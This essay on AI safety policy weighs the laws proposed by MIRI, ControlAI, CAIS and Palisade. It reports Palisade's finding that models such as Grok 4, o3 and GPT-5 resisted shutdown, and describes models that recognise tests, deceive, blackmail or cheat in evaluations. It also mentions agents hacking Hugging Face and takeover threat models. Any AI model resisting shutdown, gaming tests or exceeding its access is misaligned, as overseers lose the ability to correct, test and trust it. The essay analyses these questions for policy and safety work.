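Of Palisade's proposals, a requirement to test models needs the fewest assumptions beyond what the experiments show. Palisade found that models already on sale behaved in ways their developers presumably did not want. The results also suggest that tests should vary the wording of instructions. Grok 4's resistance to shutdown fell from 67 to 2 percent when the researchers strengthened one instruction, so an official who tried only one wording could badly misjudge a model. A legal requirement is justified only if companies would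 not run adequate tests voluntarily and if the tests predict what a model does in ordinary use. Palisade doubts that they do, because a capable model may behave well when it recognizes that someone is evaluating it. Interviewing employees as well would therefore be sensible.

The experiments support shutdown powers less directly. The model interfered with a mechanism within its reach, but the company could still cut off the model's power. The results therefore support an engineering rule that shutdown controls should be out of a model's reach. A law that lets officials order a shutdown addresses a different problem, a company that is unwilling to switch off its own system. Justifying that law would require evidence that companies might refuse or delay. If models could spread to other people's computers, an order to the developer would not be enough.

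Justifying a halt requires much more. Thorstad breaks the argument from such experiments into three steps: some current models resist shutdown in some situations; so some future models probably will too, unless developers intervene; and some of those models would resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. Thorstad accepts that Palisade's work gives some support to the first two steps but finds little support for the last. Resisting shutdown during the math problems harmed no one, and a model that ignores an instruction in that setting might obey it if lives were at stake.

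He also objects that this was one study of one task, that most of the resistance came from Grok 4, and that clearer instructions reduced it. The point about Grok 4 is true only of the tests in which the researchers told models to comply. Before they added that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 also resisted most of the time. This year's incidents make it harder to dismiss the findings as a peculiarity of one test, but they don't show what a model would do if its actions threatened everyone.

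Some AI safety researchers expect, on theoretical grounds, that capable agents will avoid shutdown, because an agent can pursue almost any goal better if it keeps running. Thorstad replies that an agent may have several goals at once, including human welfare, and that a catastrophe would prevent it from achieving many of them. The theory therefore depends on assumptions about what an AI system values and how strongly, and Palisade's experiments do not establish those assumptions.

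Someone who wants a halt must also argue that developers cannot fix the problem while building more capable models. Thorstad describes a possible fix in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference about how long they run. In one example, an agent collects coins in a game that lasts two moves, or five if it presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect more coins, while Cullen's agents choose at random between the short game and the long one. They play well at either length, but collect fewer coins overall. Thorstad thinks this loss of performance could be a big sacrifice to remove a danger that nobody has shown to be large. Success in a small game also doesn't establish that the method would work on a frontier model.

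Ladish's case for an agreement depends more on what he expects future training to produce. He thinks companies will train models on longer tasks, in which deception often helps them succeed, and that the models will get better at recognizing tests. Current methods might then produce systems that behave well only while people are watching. If he is right, even excellent results on Palisade's shutdown test would not be very reassuring.

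The experiments so far provide little evidence about that trend. When told to comply, OpenAI's o3 resisted 2 percent of the time and its successor, GPT-5, never resisted, a small change in the opposite direction from the one Ladish fears. Palisade could test his prediction better by giving each new model from the same company longer tasks under the same clear instructions and checking whether resistance rises.

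## Do beliefs about alignment explain the demands?

Beliefs about the difficulty of alignment only partly explain which groups want the strictest laws. Dan Hendrycks of CAIS put the probability of an AI catastrophe above 80 percent in 2023, but a year later CAIS's lobbyists backed a California bill that let companies train models of any size. Scher and colleagues at MIRI want governments to ban large training runs, and they argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a ban. The demands depend at least as much on whether a group thinks tests can detect a dangerous system, which laws it thinks governments would pass, and what it expects rivals to do.

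### MIRI: nobody knows how to give an AI a goal

In *The Problem*, MIRI claims that AI's abilities will not level off near those of humans, that a superintelligence will pursue goals persistently, that those goals will probably not be the ones its developers intended, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone. Only the claim about unintended goals is strictly about alignment, but the case for a halt needs all four, since there would be no need to halt AI that stayed weak or harmless.

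MIRI cites AlphaGo Zero to show how quickly AI can pass human ability. This DeepMind system taught itself the board game Go and surpassed every human player within three days. In the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's essay, a critic replied that AI had not quickly surpassed people once it became competent at chess, mathematics or programming. The speed matters because AI that stayed near human level for a few years could help with safety research. The critic thought three such years would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

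MIRI expects AI systems to be persistent because long, difficult projects require it. The chess program Stockfish changes its plans whenever an opponent interferes, but it keeps playing to win. MIRI thinks an AI that persistent in the real world would treat anyone who tried to retrain it or switch it off as an obstacle.

The claim about unintended goals rests on the fact that developers train a network rather than program it, so they don't choose the goals that form inside it. MIRI compares this to evolution. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, and people ended up craving sweet and fatty food. The craving was good for them until they invented junk food. MIRI expects AI to acquire similar substitutes for what its developers rewarded. Even a developer who knew exactly which goal to choose would not know how to put it into the system.

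Current methods mostly work by correcting behavior that people can see. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. MIRI likens this to training a tiger not to eat you, which changes its habits but doesn't make it care whether you live.

MIRI also thinks tests cannot show whether a system is aligned, because a power-seeking system could behave well until it had a real chance of taking power. Developers would have only one attempt to get the first such system right. Soares makes the same point about having only one attempt in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), a podcast episode about his book with Yudkowsky.

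On LessWrong, a defender of the essay compared this to raising a dragon. People may learn a lot from a small dragon, but the lessons must still hold once it can burn down the city, whether it grows up in a day or a decade. The defender argued that if two dozen things change between the safe stage and the dangerous one, and twelve give some early sign and researchers foresee another six, six surprises remain. The critic answered that conditions always change somewhat, yet a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so MIRI must explain why these particular changes would be fatal. The critic conceded that deception would be a good reason, because a deceptive AI influences whether anyone notices the problem.

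To illustrate the danger, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work ten thousand times faster than people. They would do about 200 years of thinking every week, although MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down. An AI this capable could kill people without hating them, either as a side effect of using the energy and materials they depend on or to stop them from building a competitor. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book treats loss of control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

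Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objected that the book relies on analogies and parables instead of the evidence its title leads readers to expect. They have an interest in the debate, since their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs with AI, but their objection has merit. The analogies with evolution and tigers explain how training could go wrong but not how often it would, and a confident prediction of extinction needs both.

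### ControlAI and Conjecture: no method, and no time to find one

ControlAI's case is simpler. *A Narrow Path* states that "we do not know how to control AI vastly more powerful than us". In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) wrote that a technical solution is still not in sight. He cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that people understand maybe 3 percent of what happens inside AI models. That figure is an impression, not a measurement. Miotti added that even if one brilliant scientist found a solution, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without it.

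The claim that no method exists is weaker than MIRI's claim that extinction is the expected outcome, since a bridge that no engineer has tested might still hold. But it is enough for ControlAI, because nobody would open such a bridge to the public. Miotti's point about other developers would justify a ban even if alignment turned out to be feasible. By the same reasoning, the ban would be harder to end, because a solution would help only once governments could make every developer use it.

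In July 2026, Leahy said the problem is "political not technical", according to a profile published with *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM*, his interview with Everlast AI. But in the interview itself, he called understanding and controlling AI a decades-long project, and wasn't sure that 50 years of work by the best scientists would be enough. The two remarks are compatible if the science will take too long. Leahy, Alfour and colleagues wrote in *The Compendium* that coexisting with very powerful AI would take Nobel-level breakthroughs and billions or trillions of dollars, and they suspected there was too little time. Only governments could provide more time, and in that sense the problem is political.

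A reader of *The Compendium* objected that a powerful system need not be disobedient. A small person can drive an enormous truck, and most armies do not overthrow their governments, even though nobody can read or edit a general's mind. Another reader replied that a coup needs many people to cooperate, which makes generals easier to restrain. Copies of one AI might cooperate more easily, though that is also speculation.

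### CAIS: competition makes everything worse

Hendrycks worries about alignment too, but as one danger among several. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers into malicious use, competitive races, accidents in careless organizations, and rogue AI that people cannot control. Time's profile *Dan Hendrycks*, published after he started advising Elon Musk's company xAI, quotes him calling competitive pressures "the largest risk factor".

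By 2025 Hendrycks was focusing on rivalry between states. He told The Washington Times (2025) that superintelligence could tip the military balance and start a new technological Cold War. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also stressed keeping AI that could be used as a weapon away from rogue actors.

If alignment were solved, MIRI would lose its main reason for a halt, though it would still have its concerns about misuse and unemployment. The CAIS Action Fund would lose very little of its case for its demands, because a terrorist could do more with an AI that reliably obeyed him, and smuggled chips would be more useful to a rival army. People who disagree completely about alignment can therefore agree on chip controls and customer checks.

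The fund's support for American leadership fits Hendrycks's diagnosis less well. If competition is the largest risk factor, a policy of staying ahead could intensify that competition. His recent call for a pause is more consistent with what he said in 2023.

### Palisade: agents that plan

Palisade Research is concerned with AI agents, systems that take many steps on their own to reach a goal. Its *Help keep AI under human control* describes the danger as "civilization-scale". Palisade wants to avoid "permanent disempowerment by strategic AI agents", which is broader than extinction because people might survive without any say in their future. Unlike MIRI, Palisade therefore does not have to show that an AI in control would kill everyone.

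The Cognitive Revolution introduced Palisade's research as part of an effort to understand the risk that people "could irrevocably lose control" of AI. Collecting and explaining evidence makes sense for a group that considers the danger serious but thinks officials don't yet know enough about it to choose a law.

### How likely do they think a catastrophe is?

People in the field often express their pessimism as a "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a similar disaster. MIRI gives an estimate for its research leadership, and *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025) reports one from Soares. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, quotes two estimates from Hendrycks. Lists of such estimates put Leahy's above 90 percent.

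| Who | Estimate | Date | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI's research leadership | Above 90 percent | December 2024 | Extinction without an aggressive policy response soon |
| Nate Soares, MIRI | At least 95 percent | August 2025 | Extinction if current trends continue |
| Dan Hendrycks, CAIS | About 20 percent | 2021, as he recalled in 2023 | "p(doom)", with no stated conditions |
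| Dan Hendrycks, CAIS | Above 80 percent | 2023 | "p(doom)", with no stated conditions |

These numbers are estimates, not measurements. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, put the risk above 50 percent in 2024 and more recently at 10 to 20 percent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such a figure is "just making a wild guess".

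The estimates may also make different assumptions about what governments will do. MIRI and Soares estimate the risk if governments do little, while Hendrycks's figure may partly reflect how likely he thought governments were to act. *If Anyone Builds It* criticizes unconditional estimates because they can hide this difference. One person may give a high number because they think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it could but won't.

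### A simple model

A small calculation helps to separate these beliefs. Suppose a campaigner must choose between a licensing law, which requires tests before release, and a halt. Let

- r be the probability of catastrophe without any law;
- a_L be the chance that governments adopt licensing;
- a_H be the chance that they adopt a halt;
- d be the share of dangerous systems that tests would catch and officials would then stop.

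Licensing reduces the risk to r(1 − d) if governments adopt it, and otherwise the risk stays at r. Assume for now that a halt removes the risk entirely if governments adopt it. Then

risk after campaigning for licensing = a_L × r(1 − d) + (1 − a_L) × r = r(1 − a_L·d)

risk after campaigning for a halt = r(1 − a_H)

The halt is the better choice only if a_H is greater than a_L·d. Because r multiplies both results, it cancels out. The table uses invented numbers, with a 50 percent chance of licensing and a 5 percent chance of a halt:

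| Risk without a law (r) | Share caught and stopped (d) | Risk left with licensing | Risk left with a halt | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.5 | 67.5% | 85.5% | Licensing |
| 90% | 0.05 | 87.75% | 85.5% | Halt |
| 10% | 0.5 | 7.5% | 9.5% | Licensing |
| 10% | 0.05 | 9.75% | 9.5% | Halt |

With these chances of adoption, the choice changes at d = 0.1. A pessimist and an optimist about alignment who agreed about testing and politics would therefore campaign for the same law. This helps explain Hendrycks's position in 2024. Someone who thinks catastrophe is more than 80 percent likely can sensibly prefer a modest bill if it has a much better chance of passing and its tests would work reasonably well.

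### How alignment gets back in

Beliefs about alignment still affect d. If alignment is fairly easy, perhaps only one careless project ever produces a dangerous system, and tests that catch 90 percent of such systems would prevent 90 percent of disasters. If alignment is very hard, nearly every powerful system is dangerous and officials have to catch all of them. If each test is independent, the chance of catching ten out of ten is

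0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent,

and the chance of catching fifty out of fifty is about half a percent. MIRI makes a related point when it says that a cautious project may stop after finding a danger, but others will continue.

Delay also has a cost. Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and hurt industry and financial markets. Let c be that cost as a fraction of the harm of a catastrophe, so that c = 0.1 means a halt is as bad as a one-in-ten chance of extinction. If licensing costs nothing, a halt is better only if

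r(a_H − a_L·d) > a_H·c.

With the invented chances of adoption and d = 0.05, the choice now depends on r, and a halt is better when r > 2c. If c is 0.1, someone who puts the risk at 90 percent should want a halt, and someone who puts it at 10 percent should prefer licensing.

MIRI's writers evidently think the harm from a halt is small by comparison. If Anyone Builds It says that a 5 percent chance of killing everyone would more than justify shutting down the whole field of AI. If the only choices are a halt and no law, that implies c is below 0.05. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The blog Bayesian Investor calls a halt "both expensive and risky" and says its author disagrees with MIRI most about how hard alignment is, so for that critic, beliefs about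 alignment explain much of the disagreement.

*How hard a problem is alignment?* also treats the difficulty of alignment as a major reason experts disagree. Its author guesses that the field is only 10 to 20 percent of the way to a solution and probably won't finish in time. Yet the author proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining some time, which is much less than MIRI demands.

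### Rivals who keep going

The model so far assumes that a halt reaches everyone. Let s be the share of the risk that comes from developers who ignore it. The halt is then better, leaving aside its cost, only if

a_H(1 − s) > a_L·d.

With d = 0.05 and the same chances of adoption, licensing is the better choice if more than half the risk comes from such developers. But a national licensing law would not bind foreign companies either. If the same rivals stay outside both laws, the factor (1 − s) applies to both sides and cancels out. The objection that China would not stop therefore counts against a halt only if licensing would cover more of the risk than a halt would, or if China getting ahead would itself be a disaster.

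Opinions about a Chinese lead depend partly on beliefs about alignment. MIRI sees no advantage in winning the AI race because it believes the winner would die too. Hendrycks's warning about the military balance gives governments a reason to fear a rival's AI even if the rival can control it. For those governments, falling behind would be an additional drawback of a halt that the rival ignored.

### Can a campaign change what is possible?

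The groups also disagree about how much the political chances of adoption can change. One of *The Compendium*'s authors, speaking personally, wrote that if the necessary rules fall outside what politicians currently take seriously, politicians' views have to change rather than the rules. The same author praised CAIS for SB 1047, so they were not arguing that every group should demand a ban. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose research group in July recommended an internationally verified slowdown, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it is still good to recommend the right policy to people who probably won't listen.

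ControlAI says that politicians do listen. Alfour (2026) reported in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that the group had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 of them, close to three-quarters, supported its campaign on superintelligence and extinction. That is impressive for a subject that other advisers had told ControlAI to avoid. But supporting a campaign is a much smaller commitment for a politician than voting for a ban, and the British government has already declined to back the bill.

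Modest laws may not be easy to pass either. Hashim, in *AI populism's safety problem*, called it "optimistic, if not naive" to bet on expert-designed rules that are strict enough to matter. SB 1047, for example, was far milder than a halt and was still vetoed.

A campaigner should also care more about how much a campaign would change a law's chance of passing than about the chance itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group could raise the chance of a halt from 5 to 10 percent, or the chance of licensing from 50 to 52 percent. Campaigning for the halt would remove 5 percent of the original risk, while campaigning for licensing would remove at most 2 percent, even with perfect tests. ControlAI could therefore be right to campaign for a ban even if it accepts that one is unlikely.

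The defender of MIRI's essay on LessWrong similarly distinguished technical beliefs from political ones. If researchers could solve alignment with a couple of extra years of testing, but society would not give them those years, the defender said, the best policy might be much less drastic than a worldwide shutdown. The defender did not think two years would be enough, but someone who did might want a short pause despite being quite hopeful about the science.

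### What the evidence from 2026 adds

Some researchers have recently become much less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported that in January David Dalrymple, a program director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of extinction risk from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had left an AI safety job the month before, thought existing strategies would be enough. He argued that models learn a good deal about human values from their training text, and that progress has been gradual enough for researchers to fail several times and learn from it. The second point contradicts the claim that developers get only one attempt.

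But several experts in the same article thought the hardest part was still ahead. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said developers were working "on easy mode" because their models weren't yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, had found that methods for supervising AI worked better than he expected, but he thought many would fail with much more capable systems. He also thought the risk depended heavily on effort and could fall to 7 percent with international coordination and serious investment in safety.

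In June, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, thought AI companies' alignment plans might work. But according to Tom Reed's summary of an interview with him, Irving saw no compelling evidence that the plans would keep working through the transition from human-level to superhuman AI, and he thought superintelligence could arrive within two to three years.

Researchers can at least practice on current models by trying to provoke misaligned behavior and measuring how well a remedy works. They call these experiments "model organisms", after laboratory species such as the fruit fly. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, told the publication Transformer that this work provides "a testing ground for iteration". Research designed to provoke bad behavior has turned up blackmail, deception and cheating.

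To someone who believes in learning from failures, such experiments suggest that developers can find a fault, train against it and measure the improvement. A licensing office could use similar tests. If it found that one company's model cheated in half its runs and a competitor's almost never did, it could reject the first model. Hendrycks could reasonably blame competition, because the first company would seem to lack the incentive to fix the problem more than the scientific knowledge.

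MIRI's argument leads to a different reading of good test scores. Its essay warns that training against visible misbehavior can teach a model to hide it, and a superintelligence waiting for a chance to act would also pass the tests. A good score cannot rule this out because it measures a model's behavior but not the reasons for it.

That worry has some basis. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal review miclchen wrote with an AI model, reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Good results are therefore less reassuring than they look, though bad ones are still useful, since a model that cheats openly is not hiding much. Tests have already caught some models deceiving and cheating, so d is probably above zero for systems like today's. Nobody knows what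 d would be for a superintelligence, which is the case that matters to MIRI and ControlAI.

### Audience, funders and location

The groups' demands may also reflect whom they need to persuade and who funds them. In Astral Codex Ten's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger recalls that when he was making AI grants, he asked MIRI why he should fund it rather than its better-connected competitors. MIRI answered "moral clarity". Offering donors moral clarity gives MIRI a reason not to soften its demands.

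Other groups have different backers. *The Prophet from Missouri (2025)* reports that CAIS received at least $6.6 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, which Hendrycks called its primary funder in 2023. In its appeal for 2026, Palisade offered donors up to $1.1 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). This funding is weak evidence that funders influenced the groups' demands, because funders tend to choose groups they already agree with.

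Leahy's career is a slightly better test, and it suggests that funding affected where he worked more than what he asked for. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause while he was running Conjecture with money from venture investors. He later closed the company and joined ControlAI. He told Everlast AI that he closed it because there was too little money for safety research.

Audience is the better explanation when the same people make different requests through different organizations. Dave Kasten co-wrote *A Narrow Path* and now leads policy at Palisade, which has formally asked for much less. Hendrycks calls for a pause, while the Action Fund, which lobbies officials in Washington, asks for chip controls and American leadership. ControlAI's British bill describes superintelligence as a threat to the army, the police and the government, a kind of danger that a Home Secretary already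 has a duty to address.

Miotti says much the same about alignment as he did in 2023, but his demands have changed. ControlAI's bill drops the joint laboratory and the licensing he once proposed. Hendrycks explained his move toward a pause by citing company lobbying and the midterm elections, not new findings about alignment.

The audience explanation fits MIRI least well. Members of Congress did ask MIRI for specific proposals, but it responded with a treaty that it says no government is ready to sign.

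## Would today's strongest AI models be legal under each proposal?

The proposals would treat the same AI model very differently. MIRI's treaty would forbid companies from training a model like today's best. Under ControlAI's bill, the makers of such a model could go to prison, though not because of the model's size. California's SB 1047 would not have covered the model.

Suppose a company trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $100 million on it. The model can break into computer networks with little human direction, and it does much of the company's research on new AI. Suppose someone later builds a small model with the same abilities using 10²³ FLOP, a five-hundredth as much.

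### Is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP realistic?

Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, that most Claude models released this year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took considerably less, according to a quotation in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread about the news. The count includes both reinforcement learning and the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Until recently, many people would have guessed a higher figure.

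"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the thread, thought the largest Claude models could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

The model's research role is also realistic. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic now reports how much of its AI research is done by AI.

### The large model

MIRI's treaty would ban the training run, which is fifty times its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit also rules out much smaller models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Doing the run secretly would be difficult, because the largest cluster the treaty lets anyone keep unregistered, sixteen H100s, would need about a hundred years to finish it. If the company had finished training before the treaty took effect, people could keep using the model, but not for research the treaty bans.

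ControlAI's draft bill has no size limit, so a model's legality depends on how it got its abilities. If the company trained it to hack, even for a product that finds security flaws, the bill treats that as deliberately helping to develop superintelligence. If the hacking ability emerged from ordinary training in programming, prosecutors would have to prove recklessness. Managers could face life in prison in either case.

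The research could be a separate crime. The company's best defense would be that a person approved the model's plans before each important stage. Without that defense, every day the research continued would be another offense. All of this assumes that the Home Secretary has issued the necessary regulations and that a substantial part of the work takes place in Britain.

SB 1047 would not have covered this model, whatever it cost to train, because the bill applied only to models that exceeded both 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in computing costs. A lower limit of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP applied to developers who fine-tuned a model the bill already covered. The bill would not have required the company to have a safety protocol, build in a shutdown capability or test for critical harm.

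Better training methods explain much of this gap. If they improved sixfold a year, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, then in late 2024, when Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, a model this capable would have needed about

5 × 10²⁵ × 6² = 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP,

or eighteen times the bill's threshold. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have had to update the definition of a covered model every year from 2027, which might have narrowed the gap.

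SB 53 has the same threshold, but it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The model would exceed the threshold if the company used more than another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to improve it.

The CAIS Action Fund's chip rules would not regulate the model itself, so an American company that bought its chips legally could train it and use it for research. The fund also wants developers to report new capabilities to the government, which could include the model's hacking ability, but this requirement wouldn't make the model illegal. Hendrycks's pause might forbid the training run, depending on where he set the limit.

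Palisade's published positions don't settle whether the model should be legal. In its 2024 comment, Palisade proposed giving companies five days to report a dangerous new ability, but only within the Commerce Department's proposed reporting scheme. That scheme covered companies planning a training run above 10²⁶ operations or operating a very large computing cluster. A leading developer would probably have been covered because of its cluster. Ladish opposes letting AI take over AI development, so he would presumably object to the model's research more than to its size. That is an inference from an interview, and he has not proposed a law specifying what would be illegal.

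### The small model

At sixfold a year, developers could reproduce the large model's abilities with 10²³ FLOP after

log(500) / log(6) ≈ 3.5 years.

It might happen sooner. Scher, of MIRI, has separately estimated the rate of "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match another developer's existing ability falls. A rate of about sixtyfold a year, as he estimates, would shorten the wait to 18 months. Critics object that the estimate depends on models such as xAI's Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so that later models look very efficient by comparison. In one of Scher's groups of models, leaving out Grok 3 cuts the estimated rate about ninefold.

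Computation totaling 10²³ FLOP costs about $56,000, assuming an H100 costs $2 per hour and runs at half its theoretical speed in 8-bit arithmetic. A startup, a university laboratory or a criminal group could afford that.

Under MIRI's treaty, a developer would need permission to train the model, and inspectors could pause the training if the model's abilities looked dangerous. A developer who evaded the treaty could train it on sixteen unregistered H100s in about 73 days. MIRI's ban on research is meant to keep training methods from becoming efficient enough to make that possible.

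In principle, ControlAI's bill treats the small model like the large one. It requires precautions proportionate to the risk that the work will improve a dangerous skill, so a model's small size doesn't exempt its developer. But the bill doesn't specify what a new model should be compared with when judging whether an improvement is material. Any hacking ability is an increase over an untrained network, but the developer could argue that the model only matches what others can already do.

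The government might also never hear of the project. Regulated computing suppliers would routinely report customers that use more than a set share of their capacity, but a customer who spent $56,000 would fall far below that share. To find the project, the government would have to ask for the supplier's full customer list or rely on the supplier to become suspicious.

Neither California law applies to the small model. The legislature acknowledged this in *California SB 53* (2025), finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future.

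| Proposal | Large model (5 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | Small model (10²³ FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Illegal to train; legal to use if it already exists | Legal to train only with approval and monitoring |
| ControlAI's licensing plan, 2025 | Needs a training license; may not do AI research | No training license; may not do AI research |
| ControlAI's draft bill, 2026 | Legal size, but possible crimes over hacking skill and automated research | The same, but harder to detect |
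| SB 1047 | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| SB 53 | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| CAIS Action Fund's chip rules | No rule for the model | No rule for the model |
| Palisade's 2024 requests | A report on the hacking ability, if the scheme covers the developer | Probably no report |

### Counting what goes in

MIRI's limits and California's thresholds depend on training compute. A developer can work out before training whether such a rule applies, and an inspector can check the answer from chips and records without testing the model. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, state officials considering changes to SB 53's definitions must ask whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it.

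But outsiders need access to the records. Nesov had guessed from public information that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After Kaplan's article, he concluded that several of them probably took less than 10²⁶, which would mean his guess was at least three times too high for those models.

A compute threshold covers some large models that are harmless and misses small ones that are dangerous, and it misses more of these as training becomes more efficient. Regulators could lower the threshold, but they would then have many more models to examine. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concluded that regulators will have to either handle large numbers of models or raise their thresholds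 over time.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that covers any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. It would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year, which would suit an office with a fixed staff. But it would also release models from oversight because someone else had built a bigger one, even though the released models were as dangerous as before.

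Another approach is to limit the share of a company's computing that goes toward making AI more capable. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), this share falls from 66 to 20 percent, and serving customers takes up 51 percent. The large model's size would not matter under this rule, but the computing the model used for research would count toward the limit.

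Companies would then have a reason to relabel their research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. Dean and Larsen concede that ordinary company logs would be too easy to manipulate but argue that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 percent. Audits of large companies would not reveal someone training the small model on a few rented chips.

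### Testing what comes out

ControlAI's rules on precursor skills depend on a model's capabilities, which are closer to what people fear. But someone has to measure those capabilities, and nobody can test a model before its training has begun.

A report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one way to test whether an AI model would help someone carry out an attack with biological weapons. Novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and testers compare their success rates. According to the report, developers who publish safety frameworks decide for themselves which abilities would pose an intolerable risk. ControlAI would leave that judgment to the Home Secretary, expert witnesses and the courts.

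In November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that skills relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming more difficult to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). When a model solves every task in a test, the result shows only that its limit is above the hardest task. A court might therefore be sure that the large model's hacking ability was high but unable to tell whether the latest version had materially improved. Tests can also exaggerate danger, since a model that breaks into a practice network may fail against a company whose security staff are watching.

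AI companies have recently discussed pretraining loss, a measure that falls between compute and capability tests. It shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Unlike a compute limit, a limit on loss would not loosen as pretraining methods improved. But Kaplan points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code. The large model could acquire much of its hacking skill at that stage without any change in its pretraining loss.

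### Waiting for harm

Under a rule based on outcomes, officials only have to establish what happened, not predict what might. Such a rule can also apply to a model of any size, though SB 53 combines its outcome rules with a compute threshold. The drawback is that the harm occurs before the rule can be applied. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the catastrophic risks covered by SB 53 as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

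After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face this summer, California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law, a loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

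SB 53's reporting threshold leaves a serious gap in a law meant to produce evidence. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law relies on companies to manage risks while generating information for later policy. An agent that escapes and hacks a company without injuring anyone is the kind of warning lawmakers need. A lower threshold would add little burden for companies, and officials would learn about near misses.

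Liability for harm has a different weakness when the developer is small. A group that spent $56,000 on training could not pay for $500 million of damage from a cyberattack, so the prospect of a lawsuit might not make it much more careful.

### Why keep a compute threshold?

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude measure. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend it as a first filter. Regulators would use compute to choose which models to examine more closely, then use tests and risk assessments to decide what the developer must do. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group that Newsom convened, favored compute over other measures of development cost but advised combining it with other criteria for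 most purposes.

A filter can be useful even if it misses the small model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. More people can reach a given ability, but those with the most compute can also reach new ones, so they tend to discover dangerous abilities first. If officials had tested the large model, they would have had perhaps 18 months to three and a half years to prepare for small models with the same skills, for example by repairing vulnerable software.

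Kaplan's figures weaken the case for treaties that depend on finding large clusters. backslashN called them "really bad news" for such agreements, and another commenter thought secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov replied that much depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. He reasoned that if Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, reproducing it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which needs chips for experiments as well as for the final training run.

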